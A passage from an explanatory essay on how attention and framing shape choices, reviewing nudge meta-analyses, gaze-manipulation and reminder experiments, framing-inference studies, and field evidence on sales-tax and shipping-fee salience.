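Only some nudges direct attention. Mertens and her co-authors sorted nudges into three categories, and Maier and colleagues corrected the average effect for each.

| Category | Examples | d before correction | d after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Making calorie counts easier to see, telling people what their neighbours do | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure | Setting a default, changing the size of a portion | 0.58 | 0.12 |
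| Assistance | Sending a reminder, helping people commit to a plan | 0.22 | 0.01 |

A reminder works almost entirely through attention if the person already knows the information in it. A more visible calorie count draws the attention of people who already knew the figure to it and informs everyone else. Telling a household how much electricity its neighbours use mostly supplies new information.

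Structural nudges depend less on attention. A default can succeed because changing it takes effort or because people see it as a recommendation. Changes in portion size depend on attention even less, and one produced the most extreme result in the data. In a cafeteria study by Diliberti and colleagues, customers ate more on days when the staff served larger portions. The effect size was d = 3.08, but Replication Index found that this was partly due to how eating was measured. Everyone who finished the dish had eaten the same amount, so the scores had very little spread, and dividing by a small spread gives a large d. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Customers probably ate more because there was more food in front of them.

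The nudges that rely most on attention therefore have some of the weakest evidence after correction, which supports the sceptics more than the overall average does. But each category combines very different nudges, and Maier and colleagues found that effects varied within all three. A reminder could work well for someone who has forgotten a deadline, even if reminders on average do almost nothing.

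### What a small average can hide

Defenders of framing reply that an average can hide large effects. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, made this objection to the whole dispute over nudges, calling such averages "meaningless means". In Replication Index's example, if apples made people healthier and oranges made them equally ill, the average effect of fruit would be zero, but nobody should conclude that fruit does nothing. Maier's group answered in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, calling variation between studies an important issue.

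Some interventions work much better than others, but there is less evidence that some people are much easier to sway. Kühberger reports that researchers have found no consistent link between susceptibility to framing and a person's style of thinking, and only small effects of age and skill with numbers. Knowledge of the subject may matter more, since the wording had much less influence on basketball experts when they judged a player's record.

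Another reply is that people in experiments concentrate harder than shoppers do. A participant has one question to answer, while a shopper may be comparing dozens of products and minding a child. Kühberger cites some research that supports this, in which time pressure made framing effects larger and careful deliberation made them smaller. But a distracted shopper may also never read the label that carries the frame, in which case it can't influence her. Field experiments on fees and taxes are a better guide than questionnaires because they measure ordinary purchases.

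The strongest reply to sceptics is that sellers can test many frames and keep the best one, as advertisers do using redemption codes. Suppose a seller has 20 possible frames whose true effects on the share of customers who buy follow a bell curve centred on zero, with about two thirds of them between −2 and +2 percentage points. The best of the 20 will typically raise the share by about 3.7 points, even though the average frame has no effect.

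The seller still has to find the best frame. If each version goes to only 200 customers, as in the example of the letter, the winner will be decided mostly by luck. It will appear to add about 8 points but will really add only about 1.7. With 20,000 customers for each version, the seller will usually pick the best frame or one nearly as good, and will get almost the full 3.7 points. Choosing winners from small, noisy tests also exaggerates the effects reported in journals. A large website has enough customers to run the bigger test every week, but a corner shop will never have enough to run it at all.

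## Does moving attention alone change what people choose?

A seller who tests 20 frames finds out which one sells best, but not whether it worked by shifting customers' attention or by giving them information. People tend to choose whatever they have looked at longest, which is the simplest evidence that attention matters. But a shopper may look at a cake for a long time because she already wants it. Gwinn, Leber and Krajbich, in *The spillover effects of attentional learning on value-based choice*, describe research by Shimojo and colleagues in which people's eyes moved increasingly towards the option they went on to choose.

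People may look longer at something because they already want it, rather than want it because they looked. This problem is called reverse causation. If that is what happens, a shop that gets people to look longer at its cakes won't sell more of them. To find out, researchers have to direct people's attention themselves, in a way unrelated to what those people want.

### Showing one option for longer

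In 2008, Armel, Beaumel and Rangel shifted people's attention by controlling how long they saw each of two snacks. Photographs of the snacks alternated on a screen, one for 0.9 seconds at a time and the other for 0.3 seconds, until each had appeared six times. The researchers randomly selected which snack to show longer. Participants had not eaten for four hours, and for the next half hour they could eat only the snack they had picked in one of their choices. Later experiments used art posters and foods that many people dislike, such as Spam and baby food.

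| Items | Participants | Change in the chance of choosing an item when it had the longer showings (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Liked snacks | 60 | +7.3 |
| Liked and neutral foods | 105 | +11.2 |
| Disliked foods | The same 105 | −7.0 |
| Art posters | 98 | +9.7 |

The first result, with a p-value of 0.07, could be due to chance, but the other three were statistically significant. Showing a food for longer made people more likely to choose it if they liked it and less likely if they disliked it, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. This reversal also makes it unlikely that participants were trying to please the researchers, because someone who thought she was supposed to pick the food shown longer would have picked it whether or not she liked it.

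Armel and her colleagues used conditions that favoured a large effect. They paired items that each person had rated almost equally, so a small influence could decide the choice, and they showed only one item at a time. *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* describes an experiment in which 50 adults chose between foods on marked "shelves" on a screen. Sometimes both foods were visible, and sometimes a food appeared only while the person was looking at its shelf. Attention biased choices about half as much when both foods were visible, as they usually are in a shop.

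Packaging can draw people's attention without controlling where they look. In *Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice*, Mormann, Navalpakkam and colleagues made some foods stand out more than others. When people chose very quickly, this influenced them more than their own preferences did. The bias grew when they had another mental task to do, and it was especially strong when they didn't much prefer either food. But Gwinn and colleagues point out that when people see a picture for only about a tenth of a second, a brighter one may be easier to recognise, so they may pick that food because they know what it is.

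### Interrupting people at the right moment

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) let people look wherever they liked but controlled when they had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". A computer had secretly picked one answer at random as the target. It prompted participants to decide once they had looked at the target for at least 0.75 seconds and at the other answer for at least 0.25 seconds, or after three seconds if that hadn't happened.

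People chose the target 58.2% of the time in an experiment with 20 participants and 55.4% in a repeat with 21. In interviews afterwards, nobody had noticed that their eyes affected the timing. But these figures leave out trials that ran out of time, and leaving them out can create an apparent effect where there is none.

Suppose the timing has no influence, and a participant prefers the target in 50 of 100 trials and the other answer in the other 50. When she prefers the other answer, she may barely look at the target, so suppose 10 of those trials run out of time. Dropping them raises the target's share of choices from 50% to 55.6% (50 of 90), even though her preferences haven't changed.

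When Pärnamets and colleagues counted every trial, the results fell to 53.8% and 53.3%, still significantly above half. Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment in 2018. Falandays and Spivey (2020) report in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* that the repeat showed an effect on some judgments about what people saw, but that the effect on moral judgments disappeared once Newell and Le Pelley counted every trial.

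Falandays and Spivey suspected that the new participants had firmer opinions about the original statements, leaving less room for timing to matter. They wrote moral questions that split a pilot sample roughly evenly and gave them to 56 students. The students chose the target in 62.7% of the trials that didn't time out, but in only 52.3% of all trials. They chose it in only 20% of the trials that timed out, so leaving those trials out greatly exaggerates the effect.

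Whether 52.3% differs from chance depends on the test. A simple test gives a p-value of 0.007, while one that allows for differences between students and between questions gives 0.087. Spivey was one of the researchers on the original study, so this is not an independent confirmation. At best, the timing changes a few answers in a hundred, on questions people are nearly undecided about.

Even a large effect would not rule out reverse causation. If a person's eyes follow her wavering opinion, a computer that asks for her answer after she has been looking at "never justifiable" will tend to ask while she is leaning that way. Pärnamets and colleagues conclude that gaze influences the decision, but their experiment shows only that the timing of the question influences it.

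Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018) also interrupted people's decisions, and had the same difficulty deciding which trials to count. In a second experiment, they showed new participants the options one at a time, copying the order and timing of glances from people who had chosen freely, so the new participants' preferences couldn't guide where they looked. They estimated that at most about 11% of the link between attention and choice came from the imposed attention, which changed choices by only about 1.2% overall. Most of the link came from preferences guiding attention, so the usual correlation between looking and choosing greatly overstates what a seller could gain by directing people's eyes.

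### Training people where to look

Gwinn and colleagues wanted to influence attention without interfering with the choice. Participants first did 200 visual searches for a letter T among rotated Ls. The T was on one side of the screen 75% of the time, and people came to find it roughly half a second faster on that side. They then chose between pairs of foods they had rated almost equally, taking as long as they liked. The foods appeared on random sides, so the search task gave participants no reason to prefer either food.

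The results were small and inconsistent across four experiments. In the first and fourth, people chose food from the trained side significantly more often. The effect was borderline in the third and not significant in the second, which had the most participants. The combined data favoured an effect by 332 to 1, but even the fifth of participants who had responded most strongly to the training had a bias of only 2.3 percentage points. The bias disappeared after training in the opposite direction.

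Gwinn and colleagues tracked eye movements in the fourth experiment. The training made people more likely to look first at the favoured side, but they didn't spend more time looking at it. The standard drift-diffusion model doesn't easily explain this, because it gives no extra weight to what people see first. It also fits the moral choices imperfectly, because the answer people looked at last mattered much more than how long they looked at each. A shop display may therefore influence a customer more by being the first or last thing she sees than by holding her gaze longer.

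### Moving attention between attributes

All of these experiments moved attention between options, but the laptop buyer's choice changed because she neglected an attribute that both laptops had. Fisher's second study came closer to her case by directing people's attention to one part of an option.

As in his first study, each option paired a liked food with a disliked one. The four foods appeared one at a time, in random order. One was shown for 0.5 to 0.85 seconds and the others for about 0.25 seconds each. An eye tracker checked that the person was looking. The 33 participants made the same 50 choices four times, with a different food shown longer each time.

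People were 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose the left pair when the extra time went to a food in that pair than when it went to a food on the right. The effect was smaller than Fisher's model predicted, and it appeared with both liked foods (2.6 points) and disliked ones (1.9 points).

The second figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention raises an attribute's weight. If looking longer at the sardines makes them count for more, people should be less likely to choose the pair that includes them. Fisher suggests that the relationship may reverse when options have several attributes. His model can allow for this because looking at either food also makes the whole pair count for more, which helps the pair if its good food outweighs its bad one. A simpler explanation is that people slightly favour whichever side they have just looked at longer, whatever is there.

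In 2011, Hare, Malmaud and Rangel directed attention between attributes more openly, by asking people who were not dieting to consider the healthiness of foods during some choices. With this cue, people chose healthier foods, and a brain region that tracks the value of options responded more strongly to healthiness. The instruction directs attention to health, but it can also sound like advice, and some participants may have been working out for the first time how healthy a snack was.

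### Reminders of what people already know

Conlon's experiment with cash values comes closest to the laptop buyer's case. He had 590 people in the United States make 80 choices online between Option A and Option B, and paid them for one choice picked at random.

Option A was a sure payment, averaging about 40 cents, plus a lottery that paid $1 or $2 if five dice added up to 12 or less. The instructions explained the lottery, but the screens where people made their choices didn't mention it. Option B was some pennies, nickels and dimes plus three coloured boxes. Participants had ranked three possible colours for each box by how much they liked them. A box in their favourite colour was worth 20 cents, one in their second choice 10 cents and one in their last choice nothing.

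Since every attribute paid cash, 10 cents from one should have mattered as much as 10 cents from another. The table shows results from the first 20 choices, before anyone saw a reminder.

| Attribute | Effect of an extra 10 cents on the chance of choosing that option (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Option A's sure payment | 12.8 |
| Option B's coins | 9.6 |
| Option B's boxes | 4.5 |
| Option A's lottery | 1.4 |
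| Any attribute, if people always chose the better-paying option | About 13 |

The gaps were similar among the 74% of participants who correctly gave the value of every coin and colour at the end, so not knowing the values doesn't explain them. Even these participants often chose as if a gold box were worth less than they knew it was.

For the next 20 choices, most participants saw a message on every screen about the value of one of Option B's attributes. Before they began, everyone had to correctly answer a question confirming that they understood the messages' topics were random and no more likely to matter than anything else.

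Before the messages, an extra 10 cents from the chosen attribute raised the chance of choosing Option B by 7.4 percentage points. With the messages, the same 10 cents raised it by 12.5 points, a 69% larger effect. This was close to the 13 points expected if people had always chosen the better-paying option. Among people who already knew all the values, the effect grew by 77%.

By drawing attention to one attribute, the messages made people about 10% less responsive to all the others combined. Because there were many other attributes, the total loss was about three quarters of the gain. Almost all of it came from Option B's own other attributes, just as a car salesman who keeps talking about the sound system may distract the buyer from the car's other good points. This helps explain why the messages raised overall demand for Option B by only 2.2 points, despite their large effect on the attribute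 they described.

Directing people's attention also improved their choices. In a separate experiment with 211 people, Conlon arranged the values so that one attribute always determined which option paid more. Messages about that attribute reduced the share of wrong choices by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points for messages about other attributes. The other messages may have helped because people had been choosing Option B too rarely, so any reminder of its merits was useful.

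In the main experiment, people who stopped seeing messages about an attribute remained almost as responsive to it as those who still saw them. When people instead saw a message about a different attribute, their responsiveness to the first fell to roughly the level of people who had never seen a message. Conlon (2024) puts this drop at 44% in *Attention, Information, and Persuasion*, an earlier paper on the same experiment.

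### How bad news raised demand

On average, participants thought they had a 27% chance of winning Option A's lottery, when the real chance was about 10%. In the last 20 choices, Conlon showed a third of participants a reminder of the lottery and its prize. Another third saw the same reminder with the true odds, and the rest saw no message.

Demand for Option A rose by 9.1 points among people who saw the reminder without the true odds. It also rose by 5.1 points among people who saw the odds, even though learning them should have made the option less attractive.

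The attention formula shows how this can happen. Take a participant who could win $1 and believes she has a 27% chance, so she would value the lottery at 27 cents if she considered it fully. Going by the table, people responded to the lottery about 11% as strongly as to the sure payment. If she gives the sure payment her full attention, the lottery adds only about 3 cents (0.11 × 27) to the value she places on Option A. Now suppose either message raises her attention to the lottery to one half.

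| | Value she would give the lottery at full attention | Attention weight | Value that counts in her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 27 cents | 0.11 | 3 cents |
| Reminder without odds | 27 cents | 0.5 | 13.5 cents |
| Reminder with true odds | 10 cents | 0.5 | 5 cents |

The bad news cuts the lottery's value by almost two thirds, but she had been ignoring nearly all of that value. In this example, the news helps Option A if it raises her attention above about 0.3 and hurts it otherwise.

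The message with the odds told people who already had the odds about right nothing new, yet it raised their demand for Option A by about 8.5 points, roughly as much as the message without the odds. The more someone had overestimated the odds, the less the message with the odds raised their demand. On Conlon's estimates, it would have reduced demand only among people who had thought their chance of winning was close to 50%.

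A company that tested such a message in a shop could easily draw the wrong conclusion. If sales rose after it published the odds, it might infer that customers had been too pessimistic about the odds, or even that customers preferred worse ones.

Conlon shows that the same mistake can distort estimates of what people value. A cent from a box was worth exactly as much as a cent from a coin, but people who saw no messages chose as if it were worth 53% as much. The figure was 31% for people who saw messages about a coin and 147% for people who saw messages about a box. The error almost disappears if a researcher compares how people respond to boxes after messages about a box with how they respond to coins after messages about a coin. The resulting estimate is 110%, statistically indistinguishable from the correct 100%. This method works as long as both sets of messages raise attention to about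 the same level, which a researcher usually can't check outside an experiment like this.

### Rival explanations

Many of these results could instead have occurred because participants guessed what the researchers wanted, learned more about one option than another, or answered at a moment that favoured one choice.

| Experiment | Guessing the aim | Learning more about one option | Timing of the answer |
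|---|---|---|---|
| Longer showings (Armel, Beaumel and Rangel) | Unlikely, because the effect reversed for disliked foods | Possible | Ruled out, because the total viewing time was fixed |
| Timed questions (Pärnamets and colleagues) | Unlikely, because nobody noticed the link to their gaze | Possible | This is what the researchers manipulated |
| Trained attention (Gwinn and colleagues) | Unlikely, because the search and the choices were separate tasks | Unlikely, because people could study both foods freely | Ruled out, because people answered when they liked |
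| Longer look at one food (Fisher) | Possible | Possible | Unlikely, because people answered only after seeing all four foods |
| Reminders about cash values (Conlon) | Unlikely | Unlikely for coins | Ruled out, because people answered when they liked |

Conlon's participants could have treated each message as a hint, or gone along with it to be helpful. He told them that the topics were random, which makes it unlikely that they took the messages as hints, although because of a coding error he doesn't know how many people understood this the first time. As for helpfulness, he cites experiments in which openly asking participants to change their behaviour as a favour had only a small effect. His own participants would have had to guess what he wanted, and would sometimes have lost money by doing it.

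He adds that when he asked people how they had made their choices, nobody mentioned trying to please him. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only seven of the 590 mentioned the messages, which clearly affected many more. People who didn't report the messages might not have reported a wish to be helpful either.

Learning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out in the gaze experiments. The participants in Armel and her colleagues' study already knew the snacks, but a longer look gave them more time to remember how each one tasted. In Gossner and colleagues' model, such remembering is a form of learning, and the model predicts the same reversal for disliked items when people must choose one of two. We therefore can't tell from the reversal whether attention changed how much weight people gave the foods or what they remembered about them.

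Conlon's switch of messages provides a better test. If the first message had taught people what a gold box was worth, they would still have known it after the message switched to dimes, so the effect should have lasted. Instead, it vanished. This result also counts against the idea that people had been avoiding attributes whose value they were unsure of, because 20 reminders should have removed any doubt permanently.

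The messages may still have done more than direct attention. With "Remember, a gold top box adds $0.20!" on the screen, readers don't have to recall the value of the colour, so they can more easily include it in a quick sum. The lottery message may have reminded people of something they had forgotten, since nothing else on the screen mentioned the lottery. Both effects count as attention in Conlon's sense because they change how much a known fact influences the choice, but they don't show that people ignored something they had clearly in mind.

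The coin messages come closest to showing that moving attention alone changes choices, because nobody needs help remembering what two dimes are worth. They raised the effect of an extra 10 cents by about a fifth, from 10.1 to 12.2 points, while the box messages nearly tripled it. The effect for coins had less room to grow, since even full attention would have raised it to only about 13 points. But a seller whose customers already have a feature clearly in mind should expect a gain closer to a fifth than to the 69% average.

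## Do framing effects survive when the frame tells the listener nothing?

Conlon told his participants that the topic of each message was random. Most framing experiments include no such warning, so people may infer something from wording that the experimenter assigned by chance.

If framing effects come from inferences about the speaker, they should shrink when the listener knows that the speaker had no choice of words or wants her to choose badly. If they come from attention or from the pleasant or unpleasant feel of a word, they should persist, because a word like "fat" stands out and sounds bad no matter who picked it.

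| What the listener knows | Prediction if the effect comes from inference | Prediction if it comes from attention or feeling |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly speaker chose the words freely | Normal effect | Normal effect |
| Chance or circumstance dictated the words | No effect | Normal effect |
| An opponent chose the words | No effect, or a reversed one | Normal effect |

### When the speaker had no choice

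Leong asked 439 students to imagine recruiting for a basketball team. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen whether to report each player's shots made or shots missed, and the rest read that a computer had chosen at random. The students then rated a player who had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. They gave higher ratings when they read "made", whether a recruiter or a computer had picked the word.

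Two further experiments described a friend at the supermarket who picks up ground beef with a torn label. In one, with 436 students, the tear sometimes left only one figure, either lean or fat, and the friend read it out. In the other, with 381 students, the friend sometimes used the missing figure, saying "85% lean" when the label showed only the fat. His wording should have told the listener more in those cases, because he had chosen it over the printed figure. Neither change made a detectable difference.

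Leong's test statistics imply the following effect sizes, assuming groups of equal size.

| Conditions compared | Average framing effect (d) | Effect in whichever condition had the smaller one (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter or computer picks the wording | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Friend can read the label, or the tear dictates the wording | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Tear dictates the wording, or the friend works around it | 0.29 | 0.26 |

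These experiments make it unlikely that the effect disappears when the speaker has no choice, but they were too small to rule out a moderate reduction. The basketball experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a halving of the effect.

Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, found a more mixed pattern. They ran six preregistered experiments (with plans recorded in advance) on 1,211 people. One of their examples is a gamble described as having either a "90% chance of winning" or a "10% chance of losing", where a listener might take the first wording as a hint to accept the risk. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose a frame occasionally weakened the framing effect, particularly in within-subject designs, where the same person responds under more than one condition. Someone who meets both a free speaker and a constrained one can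 easily notice the difference, and may guess what the researchers expect. A shopper usually sees one label with nothing to compare it to, so experiments that show each person only one condition are closer to that situation.

Leong doesn't take the persistence of the effect as evidence against inference. Sher and McKenzie had already compared framing to facial expressions. Sue may still look happy to Bob even if he knows that a nervous disorder turns up the corners of her mouth. Listeners may likewise interpret frames through a fast habit that they can't suppress even when they know how the speaker came to use the words. Speakers may be acting on habit too. When Honda and colleagues gave speakers a reference point in a cover story, only around half said that it had guided their choice of frame.

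The first torn-label experiment offers some support for the habit explanation. Participants rated how lean or fatty the beef was compared with other beef on the market, which is the inference that "lean" or "fat" is supposed to prompt, and they kept making it even when the tear had determined the wording. But the habit explanation also makes the inference theory harder to test. If a smaller effect shows that people are inferring and an unchanged effect shows that they are inferring out of habit, neither result can count against the theory.

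### When the speaker is an opponent

Competition reduced framing effects more reliably. When Ghasemi and colleagues made the relationship between speaker and listener competitive rather than collaborative, the effect consistently shrank, whether each person saw one condition or several. They conclude that people can be sensitive to how informative a frame is, and that competition prompts them to draw inferences more readily than a speaker's freedom of choice does.

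This is the best evidence that inference contributes to framing effects on preferences, since a word should sound just as good or bad when an opponent says it. It doesn't show how much inference contributes, because a listener may react against an opponent's hint instead of just ignoring it. Suppose a hopeful wording normally raises her rating of a gamble by 5 points, 3 through attention and 2 through inference. If chance picks the wording, the effect should fall to 3. If an opponent picks it, she may suspect that he wants her to gamble and lower her rating by 3 points. The wording then has no overall effect, although attention still adds 3 points. People may also pay less attention to anything an opponent tells them.

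Leong studied competition with a game that 73 pairs of students played for 32 rounds. The speaker saw two cups and described one of them, the target, by how full or how empty it was. The listener saw only this description and guessed whether the target was fuller or emptier than the other cup. Both players then learned whether the guess was right. In the first 16 rounds, each player earned a point for a correct guess. In the last 16, the speaker earned a point only when the listener guessed wrong.

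| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker says "full" when the target is the fuller cup | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker says "full" when the target is the emptier cup | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guesses "fuller" after hearing "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guesses "fuller" after hearing "empty" | 33% | 50% |

Once speakers' and listeners' interests conflicted, speakers stopped signalling which cup was fuller and listeners stopped treating the wording as a signal. Correct guesses fell from 77.6% to 54.3%. Leong describes a similar result from a game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, in which one player set a default for another. People accepted the default 90% of the time when the two players' interests matched and 58% when they didn't.

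The cup game doesn't show whether listeners reasoned about the speaker's motives or just learned from the feedback that his words no longer helped. Part of the result with shared interests may come from the question, which asked whether the target was "fuller" or "emptier". A listener who hears "full" can just answer "fuller". When Leong had another 49 pairs with shared interests say how the hidden cup compared with the target, the expected code and the opposite code each accounted for 40% of rounds. Nobody in the game judged how good anything was, so it can't show whether a pleasant word would still have made something more appealing.

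In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie suggest that framing may be an ineffective policy tool when policymakers and the public have different interests. A butcher and his customers also have different interests, but nobody tells the customers after each purchase whether "75% lean" misled them. They may take much longer than the students did to become wary, if they ever do.

### Noticing the implication and resisting it

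Listeners sometimes object to what a frame implies. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" says the two are equal, but makes boys the standard of comparison and so implies that boys are better. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested this with 597 American adults, who read a short report on a study that had found equal performance. The report compared girls to boys in one version and boys to girls in the other. Participants then chose which gender was naturally more skilled at math, and copied out the part of the report that had most influenced them.

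| | Chose boys after "girls do as well as boys" | Chose boys after "boys do as well as girls" | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not cite the comparison (29% of participants) | 77% | 35% | 42 |
| Cited the comparison (71%) | 51% | 29% | 22 |

Holmes and colleagues also measured how well people read implied meaning, using eight questions about two invented groups. Some questions gave a journalist's private belief about which group was better at something and asked which sentence he would probably write. Others gave the sentence and asked what he believed. People who had chosen the gender their report implied was better averaged 0.80, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Guessing would average 0.50. The link remained when the researchers controlled for reflective thinking and skill at judging other people's mental states.

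The difference in scores is modest, and people who read implied meaning well may differ in other ways. But the direction of the framing effect is hard to explain by attention alone. "Girls do as well as boys" is about girls and names them first, so if standing out improved a group's rating, this wording should have helped girls.

People who cited the comparison scored about as well on implied meaning as those who didn't (0.77 and 0.75), so they had not missed its implication. The two groups' answers differed significantly only when the wording favoured boys. Holmes and colleagues think that many of those who cited the comparison recognised the stereotype and rejected it. But the wording still moved this group's answers by 22 points, so their resistance was only partial.

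When the report compared children from Montana and Wyoming, people had no stereotype to resist, and those who cited the comparison in explaining their answers were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Overall, 65% thought Montana's children were better at math when the wording implied it, compared with 43% when it implied the reverse. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for resistance is indirect, because it comes from comparing separate experiments and from people's own explanations of their answers. Participants also had to pick one group after reading that the two were equal. Many probably had no firm opinion, so a hint would have swayed them more easily.

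### Whether people want to correct their answers

Kahneman eventually proposed letting people judge their own framing effects. On this view, someone is inconsistent only if she answers two versions of a question differently and, after considering both, doesn't think the differences between them justify her different answers.

McKenzie and colleagues describe unpublished experiments that come close to this test. In their beef study, 45% of people rated "85% lean" and "15% fat" differently. Participants then saw the two descriptions side by side, were told that only the wording differed, and could change their ratings. Only 15% did, mostly to make the two match, so at least 30% of all participants, or two thirds of those who had shown the effect, kept different ratings.

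Participants then read one argument for description invariance and another for information leakage. Only 2% changed their ratings. Participants' average judgment of how reasonable it was to rate the descriptions differently rose slightly, from 4.7 to 5.4 on an 11-point scale, still just below the midpoint of 6.

In another experiment, participants considered a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of people or that 20% remain sick. Just over half thought the patient would benefit from letting the doctor's wording influence her, and reading arguments for or against this made no significant difference. The majority's answer is sensible if the doctor chose his words freely. Keeping two ratings for the same beef is harder to defend, because by then people had received both descriptions from the same source, and neither revealed anything about the speaker that the other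 didn't. They may have wrongly applied a rule that works in conversation.

McKenzie and colleagues also gave people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. The certain programme was chosen by 71% when they read about lives saved and 55% when they read about deaths, and about 20% showed the framing effect across their own two answers. On a scale from −3 to 3 for how reasonable it is to answer the two versions differently, those people gave an average rating of 1.3 and everyone else gave 0.1. Arguments for and against consistency barely changed these views. The figures cover only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a question about the arguments, so they may not represent people who found the arguments confusing.

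Some people do feel the conflict. The philosopher Joshua Knobe wrote on The Experimental Philosophy Blog in 2025 that the certain programme seems right to him in one version and the gamble seems right in the other, but that it also seems impossible for the right answer to differ. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer knows it is one. If others feel the same way, some people may leave an answer unchanged without endorsing it. Endorsing an answer also doesn't show what caused it, since a person whose attention had shifted could still defend her choice afterwards.

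### What each explanation can claim

The case that framing works through inference is strongest for descriptions of a single thing, such as beef or a basketball player. In Leong's earlier basketball study, other people's inferences were enough to reproduce the framing effect, and Ghasemi and colleagues found that effects shrink when the speaker is an opponent. But people seem to do little deliberate reasoning about why the speaker chose his words, because they respond almost as usual when they know that he didn't choose them. Remembering that a butcher wants to sell his beef therefore probably protects a shopper better than knowing that his label came from a template.

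Attention and feeling may explain the rest, but nobody has measured how large that share is. The case for inference is much weaker in the disease problem, since researchers have yet to show that the wording gives people a reason to prefer one programme. Some tests can't distinguish between the explanations. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* reports that people's ability to hold information in mind was unrelated to how strongly framing affected them. A theory based on implied meaning predicts this, and so does one in which people follow a gut reaction without checking it.

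A cleaner experiment would have some participants toss a coin to decide whether they see a pack's percentage of lean meat or of fat, and others get the wording from a friend who knows about beef. Half of each group would learn how much fat similar beef contains. To allow for Levin and Gaeth's averaging model, the other half would learn something equally useful, such as how other buyers rated the taste. If the wording still mattered to people who had tossed the coin and knew the typical fat content, inference from the wording would be an unlikely explanation.

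Varying the fat content from pack to pack would then help separate the effects of attention and feeling. If the word "fat" draws attention to fat, people who see it should react more strongly to each extra percentage point of fat. If the word just sounds bad, they should lower their ratings of every pack by about the same amount. The experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that the coin toss halves an effect of d = 0.4. That is seven times as many as took part in the experiment with the randomly chosen basketball statistics.

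## How large are the effects in shops and on screens?

Shops and websites can run experiments on thousands or millions of customers who are spending their own money. In several of these, researchers changed how prominently a seller displayed a tax or fee but not its amount, and buyers could find out the full price before they paid. The results show how much sellers can gain by keeping a cost out of view. They are less useful for isolating the effect of attention because, unlike Conlon, the researchers couldn't check what each buyer already knew.

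### Sales tax on the price tag

American shops usually leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. To test whether shoppers take this tax into account, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, added tags to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a northern California supermarket for three weeks. Each tag showed the shelf price and the total including the 7.375% tax. A typical item cost about $4, so the tax was roughly 29 cents.

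Sales of the tagged products fell by 2.14 a week in each product category, compared with other toiletries in the same aisle. In two similar stores without new tags, the same comparison showed a gain of only 0.06. The tags therefore reduced sales in each category by about 2.2 a week out of 29, or 7.6%.

To turn this into an attention weight, Chetty and colleagues compared it with the effect of a price rise. They estimated that raising the price of these products by 1% cuts sales by 1.59%, so a rise as large as the tax would cut them by 11.7%. Making the tax visible had 65% of that effect, which suggests that shoppers had been taking only 35% of the tax into account:

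θ = 1 − 7.6 ÷ (1.59 × 7.375) ≈ 0.35

This estimate depends heavily on the figure of 1.59. Earlier research on the same grocery chain put the response to price between 1 and 1.5 for similar goods. If the response were 1, θ would be about zero, meaning that shoppers ignored the tax altogether.

The tags may also have put people off just by being new and numerous, and the result comes from only one store. When the researchers repeated their calculation for thousands of combinations of stores, weeks and products with no new tags, 7% of those combinations showed a fall in sales at least as large.

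Beer taxes provide evidence without any new price tags. Most American states levy an excise tax on beer, which is included in the shelf price, and a sales tax, which the shop adds at the till. Between 1970 and 2003, states changed each tax more than a hundred times. On average across Chetty and colleagues' estimates, an excise tax that raised the total price by 1% cut beer consumption by 0.84%, while a sales tax of the same size cut it by 0.03%. Sales tax also raises the price of many other goods, which gives people less reason to switch from beer, but adjusting for this raises the sales tax figure only to 0.05%. The implied θ is 0.06, far below the supermarket estimate.

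Some shoppers may not have known about the tax. Chetty and colleagues surveyed 91 people entering the supermarket, and three quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point. The median shopper was right about whether seven out of eight products were taxable. But 20% thought that toothpaste was exempt, and a published reply, *Salience and taxation* (2012), attributes 31% of the fall in sales to such mistakes. That figure seems to come from dividing the 20% of shoppers who thought there was no tax by the 65% who were in effect ignoring it. This assumes people are as often wrong about deodorant as about toothpaste. It still leaves more than two thirds of the effect to shoppers who knew about the tax but didn't think of it at the shelf.

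### Shipping charges in online auctions

In an auction, a bidder who remembers the shipping charge should lower her bid by that amount. Hossain and Morgan (2006), in *Plus Shipping and Handling*, tested this by selling matched pairs of music CDs and Xbox games in 80 eBay auctions. One copy might open at $4 with free shipping, and the other at one cent with a shipping charge of $3.99. The lowest possible total was the same, but the copy with the shipping charge brought in $1.79 more on average. If bidders had ignored shipping completely, the gap would have been $3.99, so they behaved as if 45% of the charge didn't exist.

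The low opening price could also explain this, because it attracted more bidders, and more bidders tend to push up the price even if they all take shipping into account. To test disclosure more directly, Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, sold iPods on auction sites in Taiwan and Ireland, disclosing the shipping charge prominently in some listings and leaving bidders to look for it in others. They also studied a change in how eBay displayed shipping charges. Raising a hard-to-see charge increased the seller's revenue, and the number of bidders didn't explain the increase. But sellers who charged little for shipping did better by disclosing it.

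That second finding is hard to explain with the simplest attention account, in which bidders ignore hidden charges, because a seller could then never gain by disclosing one. Bidders seem instead to have assumed a typical charge. Suppose a bidder would pay $100 in total for an iPod and assumes that shipping costs $8, so she bids $92. The seller collects $104 if the hidden charge is $12, but only $96 if it is $4. In the second case, disclosing the charge would raise the seller's total to $100.

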